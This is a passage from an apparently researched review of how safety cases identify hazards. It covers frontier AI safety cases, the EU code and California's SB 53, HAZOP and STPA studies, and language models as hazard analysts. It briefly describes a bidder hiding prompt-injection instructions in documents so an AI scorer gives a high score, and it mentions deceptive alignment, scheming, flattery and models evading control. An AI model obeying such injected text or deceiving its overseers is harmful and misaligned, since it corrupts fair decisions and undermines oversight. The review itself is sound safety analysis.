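The remaining pattern, for "discovery-driven evaluation", comes closest to prompting a search for unlisted hazards. It starts from the premise that nobody can list every hazard of an AI system before it operates. The developer restricts where and how people may use the system, then tests it under stress. When testing reveals a new hazard, the developer explains the cause, fixes it, tests again and shows the remaining risk is below a limit. For example, if a system leaks its hidden instructions, the developer might add a filter to stop this. The safety case must also document the continuing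 search for hazards and connect it to monitoring.

Lee and colleagues include "horizon scanning", a deliberate look ahead for new abilities, threats and long-term effects on society, among the types of expert evidence. It might identify a hazard that Barrett and colleagues feared in their review of DeepMind's scheming case, that a company's staff would gradually stop understanding their own systems. Stress tests would probably miss this because they mainly show what a system does during the test.

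But both prompts are optional. The developer selects the patterns and the evidence, and a developer that does not expect surprises can choose a pattern that does not include a search. Lee and colleagues envisage software that would build the outline of a safety case from the developer's risk assessment, so a hazard missing from the assessment would also be missing from the outline.

Lee and colleagues' own case study shows how this can happen. A government piloted a system in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score companies' bids for contracts. The researchers used the comparison pattern and tested the system on 200 artificial bids. Scores were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases when a human and the AI scored the bids, compared with 3.0% when two humans did. The acceptable limit was 5%. The researchers concluded that the new process was no worse than the old one and that the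 government could adopt it safely.

The result supports a claim about consistency, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points is too small to show an improvement. It also gives little information about hazards that only the new process has. For instance, a bidder might hide instructions in its documents that tell the AI to give a high score, which would not have worked on a human reviewer. Lee and colleagues mention this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, when they explain why AI needs new kinds of safety case. They also planned to compare nine kinds of risk, including "security", but the figures they report are all for consistency. The discovery-driven pattern would have given the team a reason to look for such an attack, but they had not chosen that pattern for this system.

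### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, specialists in safety engineering and law at the University of York, object to the way AI researchers have adapted safety cases. Supporters of safety cases for AI often point to their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods, in particular the practice of looking for hazards throughout a system's life.

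One objection is that AI safety cases concentrate on catastrophes, especially on capabilities that could cause them. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal. They ask whether this becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, when someone could foresee a certain number of deaths, or when the model is also superintelligent and scheming. An engineer using the usual definition of a hazard would record the wrong goal in the hazard log before working out how much harm it could do, whereas a developer who starts with a catastrophe threshold may never record it.

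They also object that many of these cases justify only the decision to release a model. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. Suppose a company is considering a new design that would make its models more capable but hide their reasoning from people. The company should consider that hazard before it builds the model. By the time it writes a safety case for release, it has already chosen the design, and the argument is likely to be about whether this particular model passed its tests.

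Finally, nobody has settled who should choose the hazards. Feakins and colleagues think anyone who wants a regulator to assess safety cases needs to answer this. A regulator can judge how well a developer argued about the two dangers in a case, but needs some other authority or standard as a basis for saying that a third is missing.

Goemans and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, also need assurance, and that research was not yet advanced enough for a safety case covering every risk over a model's whole life. They meant their template as a building block. This is a fair reason for starting small, but it does not help a developer who treats the template as a complete safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template's CAE argument for a gap in its reasoning under the claim about novel attacks. The diagram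 does lack an argument there, but Goemans and colleagues give one in their text.

Other researchers have started to look beyond release. Feakins and colleagues say that a 2025 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute discusses development and suggests a separate safety case for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. They consider this a mistake, because decisions at one stage affect hazards at another, and separate cases could miss the connection.

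### An argument that covers a model's life

Feakins and colleagues give their own example in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that are two hazardous events: the model has capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it shows "deceptive alignment", in which it only appears to share its developer's goals. For each event, the developer must show what it did during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence for every part.

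In the weapons example, the capability comes from the pretraining data, which is too large for the developer to remove all the relevant information. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This is imperfect, so the developer adds "deliberative alignment", another method of safety training, to reduce the remaining risk. Somebody in the company then has to decide whether to accept the rest.

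Working through the stages like this can also reveal hazards that the safeguards create. Feakins and colleagues note that training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users. In their example, the person responsible for the risk may knowingly accept that side effect. A safety case that reported only how often the finished model refused dangerous requests would leave it out.

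The example improves less on how hazards are chosen. Feakins and colleagues say that their two events are only two of many, but they chose them without a published search, and the top goal is still limited to catastrophes. They would keep other hazards in a log and expect standards bodies to develop requirements for them. Their argument therefore gives a developer more stages at which to look for hazards, but leaves open who decides which ones belong on the list. They also have not tried it on a real model to see whether it helps find more hazards.

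### Company policies as lists of hazards

A developer's safety policy often determines what its safety cases cover. Google's framework lists capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Staff who follow it will look for evidence under each heading, much as a pump manufacturer might work through the FDA's tables. A reader who knew the policy would easily notice a missing heading, but the headings do not prompt anyone to look for a danger that fits none of them.

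Feakins and colleagues compare such levels with the "safety integrity levels" used in older industries, where engineers first assess the risk and then work out how dependable the protection must be. Those levels usually come from an industry standard, whereas AI companies write their own and build them around capabilities they already consider dangerous. A shared standard would make it harder for one company to leave out an inconvenient category, but it could still omit a danger that the whole industry had overlooked.

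### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines a fixed list with a duty to search. Independent experts led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. It applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced ones. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as:

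- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other risks. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, such as major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes (ALLAI, 2025). For each systemic risk they identify, they write scenarios of how the harm could come about. They then analyse the risks, reduce any that are too high and repeat the process until all are acceptable.

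This procedure goes further than the cyber template because it supplies both compulsory hazards and prompts for finding more. It works best for the four named risks, since anyone can see if one is missing. Beyond those four, the developer judges which risks are systemic, and a reader cannot tell from a short list whether the developer searched carefully and found little or hardly searched. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) does give a regulator some grounds for objecting to a poor search, because signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

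The code also partly settles who is responsible. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. It should therefore be possible to find out whose job it was to look for a missing hazard. These people may all still work for the developer, so this does not remove the conflict of interest.

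### California's closed list

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, works differently. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", and it defines that term narrowly. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

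- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risk, uses outside assessors and manages models it uses internally. Covering internal use partly addresses the complaint that safety cases start only at release. But none of the ten topics covers searching for dangers outside the definition.

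A developer could follow either the cyber template or SB 53 faithfully and miss the main subject of the other. The cyber template deals with a person who uses AI to carry out an attack, and leaves out AI that attacks by itself. SB 53 covers a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, but an attack that a person directs with a model's help does not appear to meet its definition unless it also fits one of the other two descriptions.

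The table applies the cyber template, SB 53 and the European code to five imaginary incidents, each assumed to be large enough to pass California's threshold. The answers are interpretations of the texts, and a court or regulator might disagree.

| Incident | Cyber template | SB 53 | European code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice directs an AI-assisted attack on a power grid | Yes, as a risk model | Probably not | Yes, as a named risk |
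| An AI agent attacks the grid with no human supervision | Not developed | Yes | Yes, as a named risk |
| A model helps someone release a biological weapon | Left to a separate safety case | Yes | Yes, as a named risk |
| A model manipulates people into a deadly riot | No | Probably not | Yes, as a named risk |
| A coding agent's honest mistake shuts down hospital computers | No | Probably not | Only if the developer's own search finds it |

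California's law would not cover the coding agent's mistake, which resembles the CrowdStrike failure, even if the damage exceeded the law's large threshold, because the mistake involves no weapon, crime or escape from control. The European code's headings on major accidents and critical sectors should prompt a developer to consider such a mistake, but nothing guarantees that the developer will.

SB 53 also makes its list of dangers hard to extend. Each year a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the legislature would have to address it separately.

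The narrow list has a reasonable defence. Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and that it leaves companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check what they report. Developers must also report some incidents that are not catastrophes, such as a loss of control that injures one person, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These reports could reveal hazards that the frameworks omit, though usually only after something has gone wrong. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

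### The rules and their use in late 2026

Signing the European code is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that these duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the EU AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August. By November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Regulators can therefore now ask a developer how it arrived at its list of risks, instead of relying on what the developer chooses to publish.

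In the United States, New York and Illinois have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California may soon go further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 18 November, the state announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The day before, Moses noted that no existing California law set a substantive standard that a frontier model had to meet before release.

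Developers have adopted safety cases only in part. Google has gone furthest in its published documents, with its rule for critical capability levels and DeepMind's scheming safety case. Anthropic included safety cases in an earlier version of its policy but has since moved to risk reports. In July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety work fits the European code. SB 53 does not require a safety case, and a company can comply by publishing a framework and summaries of its risk assessments. Developers may also have confidential safety cases, so the number published is only a minimum.

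## Does a structured search find more hazards than free discussion?

The simplest way to find hazards is to gather people who know the system and let them talk. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that frontier AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards.

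Older industries usually add a procedure that specifies which questions the group must ask. Two well-known examples are hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The experiments described below don't test whether such procedures work better than free discussion, because they all compare one procedure with another. There are still good reasons to expect the procedures to help.

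### Guide words

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. Under Britain's official guide to the 1992 offshore safety case regulations, oil and gas companies were expected to use it as part of their search for hazards.

A team from several disciplines, led by an independent person skilled in the method, works through detailed drawings of the plant. At each point on the drawings, the team states what is supposed to happen. The leader then reads out a guide word, and the team combines it with that intention to describe a deviation. For each deviation, they look for possible causes and consequences.

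Suppose the team has reached the tube that connects an insulin pump to the patient. The intention is that insulin flows to the patient at the set rate. The deviations below are invented, and the meanings of the last four guide words follow a table published by the consultancy Primatech.

| Guide word | Meaning | Deviation in the tube |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intended thing does not happen | The tube is blocked and no insulin flows |
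| More | Too much of it happens | Insulin flows too fast |
| Less | Too little of it happens | Insulin flows too slowly |
| As well as | It happens, together with something else | Air enters the patient with the insulin |
| Part of | Only some of it happens | Liquid flows at the right rate, but heat has spoiled the insulin |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Fluid flows back from the patient into the tube |
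| Other than | Something quite different happens | The tube delivers another drug |

People discussing the pump freely would almost certainly mention a blocked tube and an overdose. They might not think of spoiled insulin or backflow, and the guide words make it more likely that they will.

In the early 1990s, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed how ten offshore operators used HAZOP for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. They thought the method was good at producing a nearly complete set of deviations, but that finding a complete set of hazards depended critically on the skill of the leader and the team. For example, a team can discuss the guide word "as well as" for five minutes without anyone thinking of air. Rushton and colleagues also noted that the same chain of events tends to come up under several guide words. This gives the team a second chance to spot it,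 but it makes the meetings tedious, and bored people suggest fewer causes. Primatech warns that a team that chooses deviations by rote from a standard set is likely to miss important ones.

The survey also found that companies used HAZOP in very different ways. A large majority had adapted the industry's guidelines. Only a minority recorded every guide word, including those that led to no hazard. Without that record, a reviewer can't tell whether the team considered a problem such as backflow and dismissed it or never discussed it.

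Companies also varied in how they dealt with start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are often more dangerous than normal running. Rushton and colleagues judged some of the procedures deficient. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, says that when its studies missed something, it was usually because the client had not agreed to a study of start-up. The consultancy has an interest in blaming its clients, but its explanation is plausible, and even a thorough search cannot find a hazard that its scope excludes.

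### Commands and feedback

STPA, Leveson's method, starts from the commands that people and machines give one another, any of which may be wrong or come too late. The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas, divides the analysis into four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter, such as injury to the patient, and which states of the system could lead to them, such as too much insulin in the patient's body.
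2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what carries them out, and what information comes back. For an insulin pump, this might include the patient, a phone app, the pump's software, its motor and a glucose sensor.
3. Go through every command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe, using four prompts.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The table applies the four prompts to one command, the pump software's signal to the motor to deliver insulin. The last column gives one possible cause from the fourth step. All the entries are invented.

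| Prompt | What goes wrong | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The patient gets no insulin after a meal | The patient entered the meal in the app, but the message never reached the pump |
| Given when harmful | The patient gets a dose while their blood sugar is already falling | The software relies on a glucose reading from an hour ago |
| Wrong time or order | The night-time rate starts in the afternoon | The patient has flown abroad, and the pump's clock still shows the time at home |
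| Wrong duration | The motor keeps running after the full dose | The software miscounts the motor's turns |

Nothing is broken in the clock example, so an analyst who asked how each of the pump's components could fail might conclude that the clock was reliable and move on.

STPA treats people as part of the system, so the analyst can apply the same prompts to the patient. If an alarm sounds because the pump is delivering too much insulin, the patient should stop the pump. The prompt "not given" leads the analyst to ask why a patient might not do so, and one reason is that the patient is asleep. The analyst still has to think of that reason, but the prompt raises the question. It does so only if the patient is in the diagram, so the choice of system boundary matters as much here as in a safety case. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper that favours hazard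 analysis for products that use machine learning, names predefined system boundaries as a limit of the traditional methods.

### Experiments with students and practitioners

The most useful experiment on STPA (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*) compared STPA with two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

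Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Most were studying for master's degrees, and few had much experience of safety analysis. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then up to two hours to write a list of safety requirements for the software. This produced nine lists, three for each method.

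| Method | Average share of all requirements | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. STPA took the longest, but the groups using it still wrote about 10% more requirements per minute than those using FMEA and about 45% more than those using fault trees.

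Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the table's 44% for STPA by dividing each list by the total that all three methods produced. They call this figure "recall", which usually means the share of the right answers that somebody found. The averages for the three methods add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if they added the lists together without removing duplicates, or if no two groups wrote the same requirement. Either way, the figures show only how long the lists were relative to one another. The STPA lists were nearly twice as long as the fault tree lists, but nobody knows how much all nine lists missed, so the table doesn't show what share of all there is to find STPA found.

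The experiment has other limitations. It produced only nine lists, and the students behind each list counted as one group. The researchers counted software requirements rather than hazards themselves. Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard already identified, so it was never meant to produce a broad list. The researchers also sorted the requirements into types partly with a scheme of Leveson's, which may have suited STPA, her own method. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write longer and somewhat more varied lists with STPA than with fault trees. The evidence that STPA beats FMEA is weaker, particularly on variety, where the gap was only seven percentage points.

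Other experiments have tested misuse cases, which are short descriptions of how somebody could use a system wrongly or harmfully. In one, 42 third-year software engineering students looked for possible failures in an electronic patient record system. On average, those who wrote misuse cases found more failures involving users than those who filled in FMEA tables. Later experiments in the same series suggested that written descriptions of how people use a system help in finding operator errors. Sequence diagrams, which show the messages that pass between a system's parts, helped more in finding hazards inside the system.

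At least one result from experiments with students also held for professionals, who may behave differently. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports an experiment in which practitioners did the tasks at their own workplace. They tended to identify more security threats with attack trees (diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into the ways of achieving it) than with misuse cases, as students had in two earlier experiments. But they found more of the threats that arise early in a system's development with misuse cases.

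Across these results, people tend to find the kind of problem that their diagram or table draws attention to, so the choice of method affects which hazards they miss as well as how many. Teams with enough time would probably do better to use two dissimilar methods than to spend the same time repeating one. Time is a constraint, however. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) compared three methods on one boat and found the same trade-off as in Stuttgart, where the slower methods helped analysts identify more hazards.

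### The missing comparison

All these experiments compared structured methods with each other. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) did the same in a case study of one car collision avoidance system. To test whether structure itself helps, researchers would have to give similar teams the same system and the same amount of time, then have some discuss hazards freely and others use HAZOP or STPA.

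Free discussion might do better than its critics expect. After a lecture and some training, the students in Stuttgart spent about an hour and a half or two hours thinking only about what could go wrong. That alone might account for much of what they found. Free discussion also lets people follow up a worrying idea at once, when a HAZOP leader would have moved on to the next guide word. But a group without a procedure can easily spend the whole afternoon on the hazard that interests its most senior member. Both effects are plausible, and the experiments above can't show which is larger.

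Research on frontier AI has the same gap. Mylius used STPA to find causal factors that an existing sketch of an AI safety case had not addressed, but the study had no comparison group. A second analyst with the same time and no structured method might have found many of them too, because anyone who re-examines a short sketch is likely to find something new.

Leveson and colleagues had a similar result in 2014 when they applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, Leveson's team found hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations. The standard process is also highly structured, so this too is a comparison between structured methods, and it was made by the team that developed STPA.

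### What share of hazards does HAZOP find?

Jouko Suokas, a Finnish safety researcher, tried to measure what HAZOP misses. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, his 1985 dissertation, had several teams analyse the same system independently. He also compared their results with what other methods had found and with reports of real accidents. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, report his main figures for HAZOP:

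- Coverage was 89%. Of the hazards that any method in the experiment had found, and that HAZOP could reasonably have been expected to find, the HAZOP teams found 89%.
- Validity was 71%. Of the hazards that appeared in accident reports, the HAZOP teams had identified 71%.
- Reliability, the share of all the teams' hazards that a single team found, reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50% for the events and permanent weaknesses that could lead to an accident.

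We would expect a gap like the one between 89% and 71% if all the methods missed some of the same hazards. A hazard that every method missed cannot lower the coverage figure, but it can still cause an accident. Experience didn't always help, since in one of the studies the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

Suokas thought that many of the omissions arose because HAZOP works more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm. Its guide words start a discussion, which won't lead every team to the same answer as an algorithm would. In that sense, HAZOP is closer to free discussion than its forms and tables make it appear, and its results still depend heavily on the quality of the discussion.

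A later study gave a less favourable result. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 69 accidents and disturbances, 51 of them from seven Finnish process plants. They considered HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods, and judged that an analysis of the whole plant would have identified 55% of the contributing factors. The share was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misunderstandings of the state of the plant were the hardest to identify.

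Nobody had run these analyses before the accidents, so the researchers had to judge afterwards what a team would have found. Hindsight could have made the causes look easier to find than they were, in which case the true figures would be lower. The low figure for management is especially concerning because the Nimrod inquiry blamed organisations as well as hardware. A team doing a HAZOP of the aircraft's fuel system might well have noticed the hot duct, but the exercise would not have shown them that nobody was reading the reports.

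Mylius cites a trial at Google with a more encouraging result for STPA, though it also depends on hindsight. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. According to Google, they found defects serious enough that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Counting without a complete list

Researchers can't calculate what share of a real system's hazards a team found, because nobody knows how many there are. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, recognised this problem early and proposed a more modest aim, that analysts should know which types of hazard they have looked for and which they have not. Most studies instead use a substitute for the complete list of hazards, and each substitute distorts the result differently.

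One substitute is to pool everything that the teams in the experiment found. Suppose a pump has 100 hazards. One team finds 40 and another finds 30, of which 20 are the same, so together they have found 50. The first team then scores 80%, although it found only 40% of the hazards. Adding a third team with fresh ideas would lower its score without changing anything that it did. (The overlap between two independent teams can also help in estimating how many hazards neither of them found.)

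Another substitute is a list drawn up by experts. This works if the experts are thorough, but any real hazard they missed counts as a mistake by whoever finds it, so the list is least reliable for judging the most original analysts. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested language models on STPA tasks using analyses that engineers and researchers had built, and reported high accuracy. If such a test uses those analyses as the answer key, a model gets no credit for finding a real hazard that they omit.

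Accidents are a better check, because they don't depend on what any analyst thought of. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) did something similar at a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs, comparing the results of two workshop methods with risks that people had identified by looking back. But as Caseley and colleagues point out, a system may go out of service before some of its hazards have caused an accident. The rarest and worst hazards are the most likely to be missing from the record. Rushton and colleagues made the same point about oil platforms, where some failures must be so rare that fifteen years of trouble-free running is not enough evidence that the platform is free of them. Accidents are an even poorer guide for frontier AI, because its record is much shorter.

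Even with a perfect list, researchers would have to decide what counts as one hazard. *Experience with STPA* (2018), a set of seminar slides, compares an STPA with an earlier HAZOP of the same function. Four hazards in the HAZOP corresponded to nine unsafe commands in the STPA, so an analyst who just counted entries would have credited the STPA with more than twice as many discoveries for the same hazards. The STPA also contained many entries with no equivalent in the HAZOP, but it missed one hazard that the HAZOP had found. A longer list often reflects a better search, but it can also result from dividing the same hazards into more entries.

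### Language models as hazard analysts

Going through every command with four prompts is slow and repetitive, so it is an obvious job for a language model. Mylius suggests that a systematic method would let models take over more of the analysis from human experts. Researchers have begun to test how well this works, mostly by comparing the results with experts' work.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and asked each to produce a complete HAZOP worksheet. All four scored above 86% on similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The models also tended to recommend procedures for staff to follow, whereas safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard by changing the design.

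These were fairly old models, including GPT-4o. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 hazard analysis cases from the car industry. They came from a set of 3,000 original cases that certified safety engineers had produced, all about a car that accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't. Each model received a description of the situation, including the road, weather, speeds and other traffic. It had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate the danger under the car safety standard ISO 26262.

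The models were good at naming the people at risk, scoring above 0.9 out of 1 in most set-ups. They did much worse at describing how the accident would unfold in the specific situation, where the best score was 0.20. In one example, the engineers had described a car that surges forward on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a car that accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle in front. This description is plausible, but it leaves out the slope and the distance, which both affect whether the driver could stop in time.

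The ratings contained more dangerous mistakes. Under ISO 26262, some hazards need special safety measures and others need only ordinary quality management. Overall, the nine models rated 14.9% of the cases that engineers had put in the more serious group as needing no special measures. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0%. A hazard with such a rating would still be in the log, but engineers would probably do little about it, much as happened with the Nimrod's hot duct. Simple fixed rules, based on facts such as speed and distance, rated the cases better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions.

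Wu and colleagues told the models what had gone wrong with the car, so their benchmark does not measure how many hazards a model would miss without that information. It also covers only one kind of malfunction. Stronger models have come out since, and their error rates may be lower.

Studies of STPA suggest something similar but don't give comparable rates. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, which covers automatic emergency braking and electricity demand management, concluded that ChatGPT might be too unreliable to work without people, but that with careful design it could outperform human experts.

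Most of this research supports using models to suggest hazards for engineers to check. An engineer can reject a false suggestion in a few minutes, while a real hazard that nobody had thought of could lead to an accident if missed, so even a list that is mostly wrong may be useful. The tools can also introduce problems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and identifies several, such as reports released before their errors are resolved and system descriptions altered to steer the analysis.

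Reading an AI's first draft may also anchor the engineer who reviews it. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) considers this possibility in theory. An engineer given thirty plausible scenarios might check only those and not look for others. A team could reduce this risk by writing its own list before reading the model's. Comparing the two lists would also show how much the model had added.

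## Does the form of the argument change what its authors notice?

Writing the argument may reveal problems that a team didn't notice when it listed its hazards. Suppose an engineer has to support the claim that an insulin pump's alarm will wake a sleeping patient. She might notice that all the volunteers in the alarm test were under 30, which is a weakness in the evidence. She might also realise that a deaf patient wouldn't hear the alarm, which is a hazard nobody had listed. Most of the research below is about noticing weaknesses, and only some weaknesses reveal an unlisted hazard.

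### Notation and confirmation bias

A 2015 paper on confirmation bias by Chris Hobbs, who worked on safety at BlackBerry QNX, describes an experiment to find out whether the notation of a safety case influences the structure of its argument. Hobbs later wrote in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019) that this work provides "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because an analyst who uses it sets out to find an argument that the system is safe.

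The experiment examined the structure of arguments, not how many hazards their authors found. Two teams could omit the same hazards or different ones, whether or not their arguments had the same structure. Even a clear effect on structure would therefore not show whether the notation makes people miss hazards. It is also unclear why GSN should be worse than prose in this respect, since someone writing an ordinary report can just as easily look only for signs of safety.

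In the interview *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, published by Embedded, Hobbs illustrates confirmation bias with a game. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks them to work out the rule by guessing what could come next. The rule is only that each number must be larger than the one before, but people try 12, 14 and 16, which all fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. Some of his customers have gone past 40 before somebody tried 137 just to be awkward and found that it fit too. A single odd guess would have disproved their theory, but they kept testing numbers that agreed with it.

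### What QNX changed

QNX used to prepare two arguments for each safety case. It drew one in GSN because external auditors expected that format. The other, a Bayesian belief network (a diagram of linked probabilities), was meant to convince QNX's own safety engineers, who wanted to express doubt, which GSN hardly allowed. For example, training records may prove that every programmer has taken a course, but a beginner may have taught it two years ago and mostly covered the wrong programming language.

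The company prepared six safety cases for its operating system in this way between 2010 and 2016, and auditors accepted all of them. For the 2018 certification, it kept GSN but added eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Engineers record every doubt about the system's safety that they can think of, then try to eliminate each one. Many safety specialists call a recorded doubt of this kind a defeater. QNX encouraged three kinds, which the claim that its programmers are competent can illustrate:

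- The claim is wrong. One of the programmers keeps making the same dangerous mistake.
- The evidence is wrong. Somebody signed the training register without attending.
- The evidence is right but doesn't support the claim. Everyone attended, but the course taught C and the team writes in C++.

The engineers eliminated most of the doubts they raised, but according to Hobbs, more than 20 problems remained that the earlier safety cases had missed. They fixed the trivial ones at once. Others led to 13 "concession requests", in which QNX admitted to its certification body that it was not fully following some part of a standard and set out a plan to correct this.

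One problem concerned static analysis results, which programmers had to publish whenever they submitted a code change for review. In earlier years the safety team had asked whether they were doing so, and both the programmers and a spot check indicated that they were. In 2018 the team asked instead whether anyone could think of an occasion when someone had not followed the process. Some programmers said that when a reviewer sent a change back for correction, people did not always publish new results with the corrected version. They had worried about this for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

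In another case, the team doubted whether customers were receiving the regular document about safety-related bugs on time, and found that the company had sometimes missed its schedule. The team also questioned a test in which engineers deliberately introduce faults into the core of the operating system. It could not rule out that these faults differed from the random errors that occur in real use, so QNX began making them more realistic.

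This is a company's report on its own practice, written by an advocate of the new method. No second team prepared the 2018 safety case in the old way for comparison. People also pay closer attention when a method is new, and some of the problems may have arisen since 2016. Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found every example he gives, but they had not, even though the company had been through the exercise six times with much the same product. That history makes the account better evidence than an isolated success, and it is reasonable to believe that the doubts helped.

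It is less clear that the form of the argument made the difference. QNX drew its 2018 argument in GSN, as it always had, but changed the question its engineers had to answer. This fits Hawkins's view that improving the process will reduce confirmation bias more than inventing notations and tools will. Notation can still matter a little, because engineers are more likely to record a doubt if the diagram has a place for it. Hobbs told Embedded that the GSN standard has since added a way to show doubt.

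The static analysis example also differs from a hazard that nobody has thought of, because the programmers already knew about the problem and the new question gave them an occasion to mention it. In the interview with Embedded, Hobbs imagines a driverless car that correctly detects a child on a skateboard but decides that it must be a paper bag, because its designers assumed that children travel that fast only on bicycles. Asking those designers whether they remembered a problem would not have helped, since they had never thought of this one, but asking how the car could mistake a child for something else might have.

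QNX also had its engineers agree on the argument before they looked for evidence. They showed it to the people who would have to accept it and asked whether it would convince them if the evidence existed. These people typically wanted something more. This step can expose a missing claim while it is still easy to add, before the authors become attached to the evidence they happen to have. But it depends on outsiders reading the argument, so it doesn't show that the authors themselves notice more.

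### Weaknesses that a tree hides

A diagram can also make a weakness hard to see, even for authors who are looking for one. GSN arguments are trees, in which each piece of evidence usually sits below the claim it supports and has no link to evidence on other branches. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a safety case whose authors discovered after issuing it that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, but nothing in the tree connected those tests.

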